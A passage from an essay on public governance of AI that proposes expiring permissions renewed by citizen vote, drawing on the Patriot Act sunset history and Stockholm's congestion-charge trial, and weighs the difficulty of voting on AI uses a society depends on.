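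Sahoo's assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, so that no decision is final. A country could go further and let permission for each use of AI expire unless citizens voted to renew it. They would then have to consider each use even if nobody was complaining. But people, including legislators, tend to favour whatever is already in place. In 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

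A renewal vote would be fairer if people had recently lived without the technology, as Stockholm's voters had lived without the charge. People in one region of the invented country could switch off their storytelling devices for a year and tell the other regions what it was like before they voted. A region that relied on AI to run its hospitals and power supply could not safely switch it off unless it had kept enough people trained to do the work without AI. Otherwise, its citizens would have to vote on the uses of AI they depended on most without knowing what life was like without them.
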